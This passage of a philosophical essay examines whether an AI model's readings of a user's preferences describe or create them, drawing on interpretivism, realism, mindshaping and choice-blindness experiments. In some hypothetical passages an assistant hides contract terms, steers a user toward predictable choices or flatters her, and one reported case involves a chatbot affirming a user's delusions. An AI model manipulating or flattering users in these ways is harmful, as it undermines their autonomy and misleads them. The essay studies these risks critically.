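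The problem affects Ana too. Her messages don't show what she would have chosen after a rest, which is exactly where the two readings of her differ. We could stipulate that the ideal interpreter knows this, along with everything else Ana would do. But the more we tell the interpreter, the less the interpreter seems to contribute. The facts about Ana would settle which reading is right, and it would be simpler to ask how those facts determine what she prefers. Realists ask this, whereas Curry keeps the interpreter but drops the idealisation.

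### Fitting an interpreter's conception

Byrne's arguments seem to leave interpretivists with two bad options. If they idealise the interpreter, she no longer reflects how people really interpret each other. If they tie beliefs to ordinary people's judgements, ordinary people can never be wrong about what someone believes. Curry (2021), in *Interpretivism without judgement-dependence*, avoids both by distinguishing an interpreter's conception of an attitude from her judgement about who has it.

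Curry relies on a theory that people understand each other by using rough models of what someone with a given attitude is like. A model of the belief that eating meat is wrong might include refusing burgers and condemning factory farms. People attribute the belief to someone when they judge that the person fits the model well enough. On Curry's view, having the belief consists of fitting the model well enough, whether or not anyone judges that you do. He calls this *model-dependence*, in contrast with the judgement-dependence that Wright and Johnston described.

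Curry's example is George, who pretends to be an ethical vegetarian to impress his new boss, Nadia. She hears him condemn factory farming and sees him turn down meat several times, so she concludes that he believes eating meat is wrong. Her conception of someone with that belief is sound, but George doesn't fit it, because he eats meat when she isn't around and didn't mean what he said. Her conclusion is therefore mistaken by her own standard. An assistant can make the same mistake. It may conclude that Ana values free time most, where its conception of that preference includes choosing the shorter week even when rested. If Ana would not do that, the assistant has misread her, however often it repeats the reading.

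Curry requires an actual interpreter with an actual working conception of the belief, though nobody needs to have interpreted George. Different interpreters may have different conceptions. *Interpretivism and norms* (Curry 2020) gives the example of a Catholic parishioner who attends mass every Sunday and recites the creed, but asks sceptical questions and admits to doubts about Easter. Her priest and her deacon agree about everything she does, thinks and feels. The priest takes faithful participation in church life as the surest sign of belief, and says that she believes in the resurrection. The deacon expects a believer to accept the church's teaching without so much argument, and says that she doesn't. According to Curry, she believes it relative to the priest's model but not relative to the deacon's, and neither man is wrong. Her own model is a third point of view and does not overrule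 the other two.

Two of Ana's friends could disagree in a similar way, even if both knew exactly what she would choose at every level of tiredness. One might count what she would choose now as her preference, while the other counts what she would choose after a rest. On Curry's view both can be right, although they would recommend different jobs.

The deacon might later decide that the priest's model is more useful for running a parish, and adopt it. The parishioner then believes in the resurrection in relation to the deacon, who previously said correctly that she did not, even though nothing about her has changed. Curry notes that people often try to spread their models by teaching, praise, coercion and teasing.

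He is writing about people, but an assistant that talks to millions of them could spread a model much further than a deacon can. Suppose it describes anyone with more than six months' rent in savings as putting security first, and its users pick up the habit. Ana, who has eight months' rent saved but has never used the assistant, would come to count as putting security first in relation to her friends, her landlord and perhaps her next employer, so the assistant would have changed what she prefers without having any effect on her.

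This power is weaker than it sounds, because the older conception still exists, at least as long as someone uses it, and what people said by its standard remains true. Ana would enjoy and regret the same jobs as before. If her friends begin to treat her differently and she changes as a result, that is ordinary causation. The more practical worry is that a developer could make a system more accurate by loosening its conceptions. If "likes documentaries" just means "has clicked on five of them", the system will almost never be wrong about who likes documentaries. Curry could say that this conception is useless for helping anyone, since he thinks some models serve a purpose better than others, but he could not say that the readings are false. Anyone who judges AI systems by his standard therefore needs a separate way to judge the systems' conceptions.

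### Whether the conceptions make a difference

The philosopher Poslajko accepts that Curry has explained how interpreters can be wrong. But he objects that "model-dependence" labels the relation between beliefs and interpreters without explaining it. People may well use models when they attribute beliefs, but that is compatible with almost any view of what beliefs are. A realist could regard the models as an imperfect way of finding out about states in the head, and someone who thinks beliefs are a useful fiction could also accept the models.

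It does not help either to say that the truth of an attribution is relative to a model. Poslajko compares this to John MacFarlane's view that the truth of statements about the future is relative to the context in which someone assesses them. That view does not imply that the future depends on the people assessing the statements. Poslajko prefers plain *dispositionalism*, the view that to have a belief is to be disposed to act, think and feel in certain ways. Dispositionalists can accept borderline cases without claiming that interpreters create beliefs.

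Curry (2023), in *Why dispositionalism needs interpretivism*, replies that dispositionalists have to say which dispositions make up a given belief. Everyone has countless dispositions, and two people can share a belief while being disposed to do very different things. If the dispositions belong together because a single brain state produces them all, then the belief might as well be that state, and dispositionalism has become a different theory. Otherwise, Curry argues, only an interpreter's model groups them together. He accepts that this means there could be no beliefs without interpreters.

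He compares beliefs to the nutrients in a peach. Without animals to digest it, the peach would contain the same chemicals, but there would be no reason to call some of them nutrients. Similarly, without interpreters, people would have the same dispositions, but there would be no reason to group some of them together as a belief.

Poslajko had already questioned this analogy. Anyone who understands "nutritious" can see that it involves something that eats, but many people understand "belief" and still think that beliefs are simply in our heads. Curry's reply shows that something has to group the dispositions, but it does less to show that the grouping creates anything. Poslajko also gives the example of boulders, which are rocks more than 25.6 centimetres across. People chose that figure, and if they lowered it there would be more boulders, but no rock would be any different.

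In *Belief*, Mölder tries to explain why beliefs are different from boulders. Once we agree how big a boulder must be, we only need to measure the rock. To attribute a belief, an interpreter has to fit together what a person does, what has happened to her and what else she thinks, and there are no set rules for doing this. Mölder holds that people have the mental states that are *canonically ascribable* to them. Roughly, these are the states someone could attribute on the basis of all this information, taken as a coherent whole, without having to revise the attribution later. But he denies that attributing a state to someone is enough to give it to her, because a person might do that on a whim.

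Curry and Mölder both think that minds depend on interpretation, but neither would let the assistant settle what Ana prefers just by giving its verdict. Curry requires Ana to fit a conception, and Mölder requires the attribution to fit the evidence. Their dispute with Poslajko is about whether beliefs or preferences would exist in a world without interpreters, so it doesn't affect Ana's case.

### Preferences as states inside a person

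Realists hold that a preference has its own causes and effects, like a fear or a habit. Ana's preference may come from her upbringing and her last few jobs, and it helps explain what she chooses. Interpreters can study it or change it, but their opinions are not part of what it is.

A realist still has to explain what makes an inner state a preference for one thing over another. Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines that we know everything about a man called Karl as a physical system, including his whole physical history and what would have happened to him in other circumstances. From this we are to work out what he believes, desires and means. Lewis's question is "how do the facts determine these facts?", not how anyone could work them out in practice. He uses the interpreter who knows everything only to make the question vivid.

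Lewis's answer is that beliefs and desires are whatever fits our common-sense theory of persons well enough. Two of its principles matter most for desires. According to the *Rationalization Principle*, Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does. Ideally, each of his actions should have the highest expected utility, given those beliefs and desires, of anything he could have done at the time. According to Lewis's version of the *Principle of Charity*, Karl should also want roughly what it makes sense to want. Lewis suggests assuming that Karl shares some of our basic values, and that his different beliefs lead him from those values to different desires. This is less crude than assuming that he wants what we want, but it is still approximate, since Karl's training may have changed his basic values, and he may have learned to like raw eel.

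This gives realists a reply to Armstrong and Mindermann, who proved that everything a person would do is compatible with any reward function. Lewis starts from facts about what goes on inside Karl as well as how Karl behaves. He agrees that we need principles to get from those facts to desires. Armstrong and Mindermann treat such principles as assumptions the observer brings. Lewis thinks they are part of the concept of desire, so an observer who ignores them is describing something other than Karl's desires, rather than giving a rival account of them.

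The weak point in this reply is its reliance on charity. Lewis admits that we have to judge what Karl ought to want by our own opinions, since the alternative is to use opinions we don't hold. If two communities disagree enough about what it makes sense to want, they may interpret Karl differently. The basic values that Lewis thinks people share reduce this risk but do not obviously remove it.

Lewis also assumes that two people who are physically identical and have the same history cannot differ in what they believe or desire. Suppose Ana has an exact double, who has the same conversations and sees the same job offers. They differ only in their stored profiles, one of which lists free time first and the other security, on a server that neither woman has any contact with. If a stored reading could determine what someone prefers, the two women would have different preferences despite having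 the same bodies, histories and experiences. On Lewis's assumption that is impossible. Curry's view gives the same result, because both women fit the same conceptions. Some philosophers think that a person's social surroundings help determine what she thinks, but it would take a further argument to show that an unseen profile is part of those surroundings. A reading that never affects Ana therefore does not seem able to determine anything about her.

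Jerry Fodor defended a more specific kind of realism. As Poslajko describes it, to have a belief is to have a sentence of *mentalese*, an inner language of thought, stored in a metaphorical "belief box". A desire would be a sentence in a different box. Everyday interpretation is then an imperfect attempt to work out what is in the boxes. Fodor and Ernest Lepore also challenged Davidson in "Is Radical Interpretation Possible?". Davidson replied that he had never argued that every language is open to radical interpretation, which Byrne finds hard to reconcile with some of Davidson's other work. If Fodor is right, even a perfect student of Ana's behaviour could be wrong about what she wants, because her behaviour is only evidence of her mental state.

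The picture of boxes suits preferences less well than beliefs. Ana prefers tea to seawater, and no doubt did before she ever compared them, but she probably doesn't have a stored sentence for that and every other pair of drinks. A realist can say that most preferences follow from a smaller number of stored wants and how the person weighs them. Many realists are *functionalists*, who identify a mental state by its role in a person's mental system rather than by any sentence. As Curry says of this view, the role a state plays inside someone does not change when an outsider interprets it differently.

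Curry thinks he and the functionalists may be talking about different things. He distinguishes the beliefs people attribute to each other in daily life from the states cognitive scientists postulate to explain how minds work, and he applies interpretivism only to those everyday beliefs. In Ana's case, this would mean her friends and a psychologist could give different answers about what she prefers without contradicting each other. An assistant would then have to decide which kind of preference to serve.

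### What a realist makes of Ana's year

Realists can describe most of what might have happened to Ana without any special theory of interpretation. They ask what state she was in before the assistant answered, what state she was in a year later, and what caused the difference. From the answers, they can work out whether the assistant was right, wrong, or wrong at first but made right by changing her. What looks like a change may be an old preference only now becoming visible, as Keith Chen and Jane Risen argue about some well-known experiments on choice.

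Johnston's work on dispositions helps separate these cases. He replies to the chameleon example that what a thing is disposed to do is not always what it would do. A glass cup with packing inside it may be fragile even though it would not break if you dropped it, because the packing *masks* its fragility. A gold chalice is not fragile, but it would shatter when dropped if an angel who hated it were waiting to smash it. The angel *mimics* fragility. If the angel made a fragile cup unbreakable just before it landed, the cup would have been fragile until the angel *altered* it.

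If Ana turned down the permanent post because the assistant mentioned the pension only in the last line of its summary, the order of the summary masked her preference for security and mimicked a preference for free time. If instead a year of short weeks and confident descriptions left her valuing free time for its own sake, the assistant altered her. She could make the same choices in both cases, but her refusal comes from the summary in the first case and from her own preference in the second.

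This also gives realists an answer to the hardest case from Armstrong and Mindermann's model, in which all the choices a person makes or would make leave it open whether a system gave her a new want or blocked an old one. To a realist, this shows only that choices are not the only relevant facts. The state that used to make Ana choose security may still be there, with something preventing its usual effects, or it may be gone. These possibilities differ even if no choice would reveal the difference. Finding out which is true would require knowing which states inside her count as wants, and for now an assistant has little to go on except her words and choices.

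Realism is less helpful for deciding whether the assistant manipulated Ana. Realists can say that the assistant changed her preference, but friends, teachers and novels change people's preferences too. To call the change manipulation, we need a reason to object to how it came about. Perhaps the assistant hid the contract terms from her, or steered her toward whatever was easier for it to predict. Realists can disagree as much as anyone about whether such conduct is morally objectionable. Realism does provide a definite starting point. If Ana put security first before the assistant spoke, then the assistant replaced a preference she already had. A defender of the constitutive view who thinks she had no settled preference has to explain in some other way what she lost.

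### People who have no settled preference

Realism is most convincing when there is a definite state for the reading to match, and Ana may not have had one. Lewis allows for some cases like this, where no set of beliefs and desires fits all the principles perfectly and several compromises between them are equally good. One of his examples is a compulsive thief with confused desires. Ana might be another, since every reading of her requires explaining away part of her record. Lewis's assumption about physical duplicates still holds, because the same compromises are available for both duplicates, so an interpreter's choice of one compromise can't make it true of Ana and false of her double.

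Lewis refuses to accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both fit all the principles perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he says, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He calls this a credo. It states his confidence but gives no argument, so it will not persuade someone who already believes in perfect ties. But Ana's case looks more like a compromise, in which no set fits every principle perfectly, and most real cases probably do too.

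A realist who believes in definite inner states can say that Ana may strongly want both free time and security, with nothing in her that ranks one above the other. That would be a fact about her, which a reading could get right, and it would be wrong to say that she prefers either one. When she later comes to rank them, something must have caused the ranking. So a realist will treat the case in which the assistant settled her preference as another case in which it caused a preference, starting from a conflict instead of a different ranking.

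That is tidy, but it leaves out how the change seems to Ana. If she thinks about the two jobs for a week and concludes that her time matters more, she will feel that she has made up her mind, not that something has happened to her. Realists can reply that making up one's mind is also a causal process, but a special one because it works through the person's own reasons. They then have to explain how it differs from absorbing a description that someone else keeps repeating. That is difficult, because other people's descriptions are often among the reasons we consider, and most of us learned what we want partly from people who told us.

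## The view that people grow into what is attributed to them

A father who tells his child "You love swimming" may be reporting accurately, but he may also be trying to get a reluctant child into the pool, and a child who hears it every Saturday may come to love swimming. Philosophers who hold the causal view think attributions often work this way. On their view, people attribute mental states to influence each other as well as to describe each other, and they understand each other partly because they have influenced each other like this since childhood. Tadeusz Zawidzki calls this process *mindshaping*.

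### How attribution regulates people

The philosopher Victoria McGeer rejects what she calls the standard view of *folk psychology*, our everyday practice of explaining people by their beliefs, wants and feelings. On that view, we work out the hidden causes of other people's behaviour by applying a theory or by imagining ourselves in their place. McGeer set out her alternative in "The Regulative Dimension of Folk Psychology" (2007) and developed it in *Mind-making practices* (2015), which argues that learning folk psychology mainly means learning to have a mind that other people can follow.

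She compares this to learning chess. A novice learns the rules, and stronger players correct her until her moves make sense to them. The novice also begins to see from their moves what they are planning, which someone ignorant of chess could not. If her opponent then moves a bishop like a rook, she tells him that bishops don't move that way, instead of trying to work out what strange rules he is following, and they settle which of them is mistaken.

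People hold each other to norms in much the same way, including norms about what to believe on given evidence, what it makes sense to want, and what to do in light of both. If Ana says that free time matters most to her and then volunteers for weekend shifts, her sister will probably ask why and expect an explanation or a change of plan, rather than just conclude that Ana prefers money. McGeer notes how angry hypocrites make us. If we only wanted to predict them, we would only need to revise our view of what they believe.

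Zawidzki likewise describes our concepts of mental states as tools that make people think better and behave more predictably, so that they can coordinate. On this account, predictions about people succeed partly because people have learned to be predictable.

Suppose a mother tells her eight-year-old son, Leo, that he loves the piano, though he has no strong feelings about it. Her remark sets up an expectation, so she signs him up for lessons and his grandparents ask him to play when they visit. Leo may accept the description, or he may only find that people hold him to it. When he asks to skip practice, his mother says, "But you love the piano." Either way, he practises and improves, playing becomes more fun, and he starts telling his classmates that he is a pianist. By the time he is ten, anyone who predicts that he will choose the piano over football will usually be right, and his mother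 may think she was right about him from the start.

The process can fail at any point. Leo might ignore her, or he might play every day to please her and stop the week he leaves home, in which case he obeyed her without forming the preference. *Uptake* is the degree to which a person moves toward a reading after receiving it or being treated according to it, and measuring it requires more than checking whether the person complies.

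McGeer's account explains some of these steps better than others. The general norms she describes require Leo to act on what he says he wants, so once he has called himself a pianist he has a reason to practise, and his friends have a reason to tease him if he doesn't. But these norms do not require him to want to play the piano in the first place. That idea came from his mother. Similarly, an assistant that gives Ana a description of herself at the right moment may not need to do much more, because the ordinary pressure to be consistent will lead her to act on it. McGeer does not think this pressure is always benign, since some shared norms about gender or race are unjust.

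McGeer's evidence is that understanding seems to depend on shared training. We understand our colleagues better than we understand people from cultures whose manners we never learned. She also points out that non-autistic people have as much trouble understanding autistic people as autistic people have understanding them. She argues that if interpretation were simply a skill at detecting mental states, people who have the skill should be able to use it on anyone. Critics could answer that we also understand squirrels, which nobody has trained in our norms. McGeer replies that any animal that survives must behave fairly sensibly, so we can predict it to some extent, but that only people deliberately regulate themselves by norms.

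This evidence is suggestive, but it doesn't rule out the standard view. If we understand others by imagining ourselves in their place, we should also struggle to understand people very unlike us, and they should struggle to understand us. Shaping also depends on some detection, since Leo's mother has to notice that he is bored before she can talk him out of it. In *First-person Folk Psychology*, de Bruin (2016) observes that people often watch others and try to work out what they are thinking. He argues that McGeer's own account of how we regulate ourselves includes such observation.

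### Kinds of people and individual people

Ian Hacking called a related process, which affects whole kinds of people, the *looping effect*. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises it this way: classifying people changes them, and they in turn change the classification. Hacking's well-known example is multiple personality disorder. According to Cosmos Institute's *Making and Breaking Human Kinds*, doctors had identified hundreds or thousands of cases by the late 1980s, and some people thought the 1976 film *Sybil* had accelerated the rise. In 1994 the American Psychiatric Association redefined the condition as dissociative identity disorder, and recorded cases fell sharply.

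Those numbers alone cannot show that patients changed, because doctors who have a new diagnosis in mind may record it more often even if it has not affected their patients. Hacking makes the stronger claim that the classification also affected the people classified.

Ana's profile describes only her, whereas a diagnosis applies to many patients. Those patients can meet, compare experiences and campaign against the diagnosis, and if enough of them change, doctors may have to redefine it. Ana has nobody to do this with, and she may never have seen her profile. If she changes, the assistant can revise her profile overnight without changing how it classifies anyone else.

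AI systems can combine the two processes, because they often interpret a person by grouping her with others. Nautilus' *AI Already Knows Us Too Well* warns that chatbots can infer personality traits from conversation and could steer users with similar personalities toward similar conclusions. Those users would then become more alike, and the grouping would fit them better. But people could not identify with some of these groups even if they knew about them. Brown (2026) gives the example in *Recommended Selves* of users who recently bought a novelty sweater. A system can use that category to decide what to show people, but hardly anyone would describe themselves that way.

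Loops can also distort the evidence for a classification. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies Hacking's idea to people who use AI in ways that others disapprove of. Institutions treat a way of using AI as abnormal, technical defaults obstruct it, and people stop doing it openly. Critics can then cite its absence as evidence that it was never worthwhile. Ana's record is similarly weak evidence if she made all her choices from lists that the assistant sorted by working hours.

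### Making up one's mind

Ana also acts when she accepts a description, and Richard Moran's *Authority and Estrangement* (2001) gives an account of what that involves. If someone asks whether you believe it will rain, you normally look at the sky rather than into your own mind. Moran calls the resulting answer an *avowal*. It states a belief that you hold because you find the reasons for it good enough, and the belief lasts only as long as you find them so. In a passage that de Bruin quotes, Moran says that a person may not always know best what he thinks, but that what he thinks is "up to him".

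Applied to preferences, this means that Ana should work out which job she wants by thinking about the jobs. In answering, she partly makes up her mind instead of reporting a ranking she already had. But de Bruin notes that Moran's account may not work for attitudes other than belief. Ana could decide that the studio job is better and still find that she doesn't want it.

When she accepts the assistant's suggestion, she may exercise this authority or surrender it, depending on how she accepts it. If she thinks, "It has read two years of my messages, so I must value free time most," she treats her preference as a fact that somebody else has looked up. In an argument that Brown reports, the philosopher Casey Doyle (2024) objects that people who leave questions about their minds to algorithms give up the job of making up their own minds. Doyle gives the example of a health band that infers its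 wearer's mood from her tone of voice. It would be odd for her to announce that she is angry on the basis of the band's reading. The band generalises from other people, and Doyle thinks she is entitled to be treated as an exception.

Brown replies that this argument applies only to people who defer without reflection. The BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix recommended more and more series with lesbian storylines or bisexual characters. Brown thinks that such recommendations raise a question that the recommender cannot answer for the user. It can also be reasonable to learn from people like oneself, for example by finding out how they experienced parenthood before deciding whether to have a child. On this view, Ana exercises her authority if the assistant's answer leads her to think again about the two jobs, even if she agrees with it in the end.

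The timing of the suggestion may matter as well. *The Intercepted Self* (2025) argues that generative AI increasingly anticipates people's initiatives, including in how they relate to themselves. House had her own question to answer, but if an assistant offers Ana a finished description before she has begun to think, she may only ask herself whether it sounds right and never compare the jobs.

Moran and McGeer disagree about how much of this outside help is compatible with being in charge of one's own mind. De Bruin describes a smoker who keeps deciding to stop but keeps smoking. His partner suggests that he stop going over the reasons and deal with the causes, for instance by telling his friends not to give him cigarettes. Moran would consider this bad advice, because the smoker would be managing himself as if he were someone else. McGeer thinks such management is part of governing oneself.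 In her view, people easily deceive themselves about their reasons, and their best protection is to learn to see themselves as they see other people, so that they can notice influences on their thinking that are largely invisible from the inside.

McGeer's version fits Ana's case better, because she needs to know some things that she can't settle by making a decision, such as whether she refused overtime because she was exhausted. If all three refusals came after she began to sleep badly, an assistant with access to her messages could point this out, which would give her better reasons to work with.

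But on McGeer's account, Ana's authority also depends on what happens later, because it consists largely in her ability to make what she says and what she does match, by changing either one. In one of de Bruin's examples, someone who says he wants a serious relationship but works seven days a week can cut his hours or conclude that he doesn't want the relationship enough. Suppose Ana finds after some months at the studio that she worries constantly about money. She could decide that she was wrong about herself, but an assistant that still puts contract terms near the end of every list makes that harder, because she won't notice what she is giving up. So she could accept the reading thoughtfully and still lose some of her authority over the preference afterwards.

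### Parents, friends and assistants

In *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, Osler (2025) argues that people work out their stories about themselves in conversation, and that chatbots now take part. She writes that her sister would agree if she called herself bossy but might be skeptical if she called herself quiet.

Osler's sister can do this because she has seen how Osler behaves. Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that a companion chatbot has only what its user chooses to tell it, so it is badly placed to correct self-deception. Brown is more hopeful about recommenders, which record things that people would not tell their friends. These claims are compatible because a companion app has the user's account of her life, while a recommender has a record of her clicks. A personal assistant with access to Ana's messages and purchases would have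 some of both, but it could not see her face when she talks about the hospital.

Leo may discount what his mother says about the piano once he learns that she always wanted to play it herself. Software seems to have no such motive. Osler thinks people treat a chatbot partly as another person and partly as impartial technology, which leads them to trust its interpretations too much. The chatbot's training data contain common prejudices, including about what counts as a normal life. Osler worries about *narrative deference*, the philosopher Eleanor Byrne's term for letting someone else take authority over an experience central to one's life story.

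Osler also worries about the opposite problem, that users may have too much control. Chatbots tend to agree with people, so users can end up with a flattering picture of themselves that seems to have independent support. Jaswant Singh Chail, whom police arrested in 2021 over an attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II at Windsor, believed that he was a trained assassin, and his Replika chatbot reassured him of his abilities. Doctors later diagnosed psychosis. Both of Osler's worries can apply to the same conversation. Ana might complain one evening that she never sees her friends, and the assistant might turn this into the statement that free time matters most to her. She may then take what began as her own passing remark for an impartial finding.

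Digital records of a person's past can help or harm her. A mood tracker can remind someone who is depressed that earlier low periods passed. But Osler also imagines a person who has been depressed for years, and whose digital diaries make it hard for her to start thinking of herself as happy. Friends forget the past or tactfully stop mentioning it, but an AI interpreter using a stored profile could keep attributing to Ana what she wanted during one tired winter until somebody edits the profile.

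For McGeer, the most important difference is probably that people regulate *each other*. If Ana's sister talks her into the studio job and it goes badly, Ana can reproach her, and her sister can apologise and give more careful advice next time. McGeer thinks such exchanges keep shared norms working and let people argue about what they should be. Leuenberger describes relationships with AI companions as one-sided, because neither the software nor its provider returns the user's attachment. The provider can also change the software whenever it likes. When the company behind Replika did so, some users found the change in their companion's personality heartbreaking.

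Recommenders are even further from McGeer's picture. If Ana departs from her profile, a recommender adjusts the profile without asking her to explain herself, which McGeer says is not how we usually treat each other. But what it shows her next still influences what she does, so it can regulate her without the kind of argument in which she could defend herself or correct it.

Future systems might be more accountable. Dorsch's chapter in the *Routledge Handbook of Mindshaping*, *Mindshaping and AI* (2025), is mainly about people shaping robots. He suggests that a social robot could learn to regulate itself by social norms and might then qualify for moral and legal personhood. He warns against trying to build one, partly because caring for it would take resources from people and animals who already need them. *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026)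 holds that a language model already maintains a model of its user in everyday psychological terms. Such a model may be enough for an assistant to influence Ana, but it does not make the assistant accountable to her.

Users sometimes contest what they believe a system has inferred about them. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) describes people who feel that a platform has "seen" them until it exaggerates some trait, and who then question why it shows them what it does. But they may guess the reason wrongly. Brown imagines Farah, a progressive Muslim who sees many posts aimed at conservative Muslim women. She concludes that her own behavior must resemble a conservative's, and sees less of her relatives as a result. The system may have chosen the posts because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with a large Muslim population. If so, Farah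 has changed her life in response to an inference the system never made, which she could have avoided if the platform had explained its recommendations.

Human attributions can be just as hard to contest. An eight-year-old has little power against his mother, and Osler mentions families who keep bringing up childhood mistakes and partners who discourage independence. Usually, though, the people around us describe us in different ways. Leo's teacher may think he prefers drawing. When Ana's sister and her old boss disagree about her, she has some reason to think for herself. An assistant used by millions could repeat the same kind of mistake to all of them. If Ana's sister and her old boss consult it too, she may hear its description from them as well.

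### Whether this is only social influence

A realist may object that this is ordinary social influence and has nothing to do with interpretivism. Leo's mother changed what he wanted, as an inspiring teacher could have, and that explanation holds on any theory of what preferences are.

This is correct about the causal claim. McGeer and Zawidzki describe what people use attributions for, and a realist can accept much of that while holding that the result is a new state inside Leo. Curry agrees that attributions serve regulatory goals, but his interpretivism does not rely on this, because on his view Leo has the preference only if he fits someone's conception of it. In Curry's example, the deacon would try to bring the parishioner to believe in the resurrection, and the priest would try to strengthen a belief that he thinks she already has. Either might change her, but that would not make his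 earlier claim about her correct.

McGeer does think people help to constitute their own minds. She describes a person's authority over her own beliefs and wants as that of an author, because the person is actively forming the states she expresses. But that authority belongs to the person, who keeps it by responding to correction, so it doesn't allow Leo's mother to make something true of him by saying it.

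Interpretivism does add something if Leo was undecided. In that case, several interpretations fitted him equally well at eight, and only one did at ten. An interpretivist can say that he grew into a definite preference by becoming easier to interpret, whereas a realist will say that he acquired a new inner state. On either account, the change took place in Leo, and his mother's remark would not have made his preference definite if he had ignored it.

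Mindshaping is still an unusual kind of influence. When an advertiser praises pianos, Leo can answer that he isn't interested. His mother told him that he *was* interested, and once he accepted that, he had to live up to it in front of other people. If this difference matters, telling people that they like something should change them more than telling them that it is good, and they should be more willing to defend the new preference when someone questions it. Psychologists can test this by giving people labels or false feedback about themselves.

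## Whether people take on preferences attributed to them

Psychologists have tested whether people take on preferences attributed to them by giving participants false information about themselves. In some experiments, participants hear that they chose a face they had rejected, or see their political opinions reversed on a screen. In others, they learn what a computer has supposedly worked out about their tastes. Many move toward the description, at least for a while. This is good evidence that attributing a preference to people can lead them to adopt it. But hardly any of the evidence comes from conversations with an AI, and few researchers have checked whether the change lasted.

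### Preferences built on request

In "The Construction of Preference" (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic argued that people often form a preference when asked for it instead of recalling one they already have, so the way they are asked can affect the answer. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, describes an experiment in which Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson had people choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. They explained their choices by differences they thought they saw between the pairs, and nobody mentioned position.

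Psychologists disagree about how much people construct their preferences. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) distinguish strong versions of the idea, in which choosing helps to constitute a person's preferences, from a milder one, in which people work out their preferences to some degree when they choose. The milder version allows for preferences that hardly depend on the occasion, such as a starving person's preference for food. In either version, people can work out what they like partly from what they believe they liked before, so if someone gives them a false belief about their past preferences, their next choice may follow it.

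### Swapped faces

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, used a card trick to test whether people take on preferences attributed to them. They showed 40 people, most of them students, 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces. Participants looked at each pair for four seconds and then pointed to the face they found more attractive. For six of the pairs, the experimenter handed them what appeared to be the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons. In three of those six, the photograph showed the other face. The participants then explained why they preferred a face they had just turned down, and rated both faces out of ten.

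Participants missed most of the swaps, a failure the researchers call *choice blindness*. They spotted 11% at once and another 9% while rating the faces. For a further 13%, they said at the end of the experiment that something had seemed strange.

Participants then went through all 15 pairs again, with no swaps. When they had originally received the card they pointed to, they chose the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a swap they did so only 56.6% of the time. For swaps they had not noticed, they did so 43.8% of the time, which means they more often picked the face they had first rejected. Finally, they rated each face on its own, in random order. After normal trials, they rated the face they had first chosen 1.2 points higher than its rival. After a swap the gap was only 0.2 points, mostly because they rated the rejected face higher.

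People may like a face more simply because they looked at it longer, so the researchers ran a second experiment with 40 participants. Half went through a shorter version of the card trick, and swapping lowered their consistency from 83.3% to 61.6%. The other half were sometimes openly given the face they had rejected and looked at it for ten seconds. They later repeated their original choice 78.3% of the time, compared with 88.3% when they had looked at the face they chose. That ten-point drop was not statistically significant, but 20 people are too few to rule out some effect of exposure. Exposure does not explain all of the larger drop after swaps. The statistical tests in both experiments also treat each person's six choices as independent, so the results are probably less certain than they look.

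### Chen and Risen's objection

Since the 1950s, many psychologists have believed that choosing something makes people like it more. In the usual experiment, people rate a set of paintings, choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate the whole set again. They tend to rate the chosen painting higher than before and the rejected one lower. Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that ratings can shift this way even if nobody's preferences change.

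Suppose Maya's stable liking is 7 for one painting and 5 for another, but her ratings vary a little with her mood, and she first gives both a 6. When she has to choose, she will probably take the one she likes more. When she rates them again, her scores will probably be closer to 7 and 5. Her choice revealed which painting she already preferred, and the ratings moved apart without the choice changing her preference. Chen and Risen confirmed this by having people rate paintings twice before choosing between them. The ratings still moved apart, although the choice came after both ratings and could not have affected them.

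Random swapping solves this problem because it makes what people hear about their choice independent of what they like. In Johansson and colleagues' experiment, people were equally likely to receive either face, whichever one they had pointed to. The researchers therefore regrouped the results by which face people had received. In the final ratings, people who had received the left-hand face rated it 0.9 points above the other on average, while those who had received the right-hand face rated that one only 0.1 points higher. If people had just been reporting stable preferences with some noise, the two groups should have given much the same ratings.

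Believing that they have made a choice may be enough to change people's preferences. Johansson and colleagues describe an experiment by Tali Sharot and others, who told people that they were choosing between holiday destinations shown too briefly to see, when the screen actually showed nonsense symbols. People then gave higher ratings to the destinations they had supposedly chosen, and a follow-up study found that some of these changes were still present up to three years later. Johansson and colleagues favour *self-perception* as the explanation: people infer what they like from what they think they have done, much as they would interpret somebody else. If this is right, misleading people about what they have done can change what they infer about their own preferences.

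Evidence about how long such changes last is mixed. In a 2014 study by Taya and others, which Strandberg and colleagues cite, false feedback about people's choices between faces changed their preferences in the short term, but the effect was gone a week later.

### Reversed political opinions

Political opinions should be harder to shift than judgments about which of two strangers is more attractive, which few people care much about. Strandberg and colleagues tested whether the same method would work on political opinions. In their first experiment, 140 people at Lund University in Sweden rated 12 statements about health care, education and the environment. One was that the national government should take back control of schools from local authorities. Participants used a tablet to mark on a line how far they agreed with each statement, and then marked how confident they were.

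The experimenter then went over four of the answers with each participant. The software had moved two of the marks to the opposite side of the line. Half of the participants only read out the position shown, while the other half also explained why they held it. Anyone who thought a mark was wrong could press a button and change it.

Participants corrected 48% of the altered answers and accepted the rest as their own. A few minutes later, they responded to the same statements again on paper. Where they had accepted an alteration, 73% of their new answers were on the opposite side from their original opinion. A week later the figure was 41%, compared with 12% for answers the software had left alone. In a second experiment with 232 people, the figure was 67% within minutes and 47% after a week, compared with 17% for unaltered answers after a week. During the week, participants went back to their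 usual friends and news sources, and nobody told them about the trick until the week was over.

These percentages make the effect look larger than it was, because they leave out the alterations that people corrected. People were more likely to accept an alteration if they had been unsure of their opinion, and unsure people may change their answers more anyway. Counting every altered answer is fairer, because the software selected them at random. On a 100-point line, altered answers in the first experiment moved about 13 points further toward the false position than unaltered ones within minutes, and about 5 points further after a week. In the second experiment, the differences were about 12 and 7 points. So on average the alterations had a lasting but modest effect, almost all of it from people who had accepted them.

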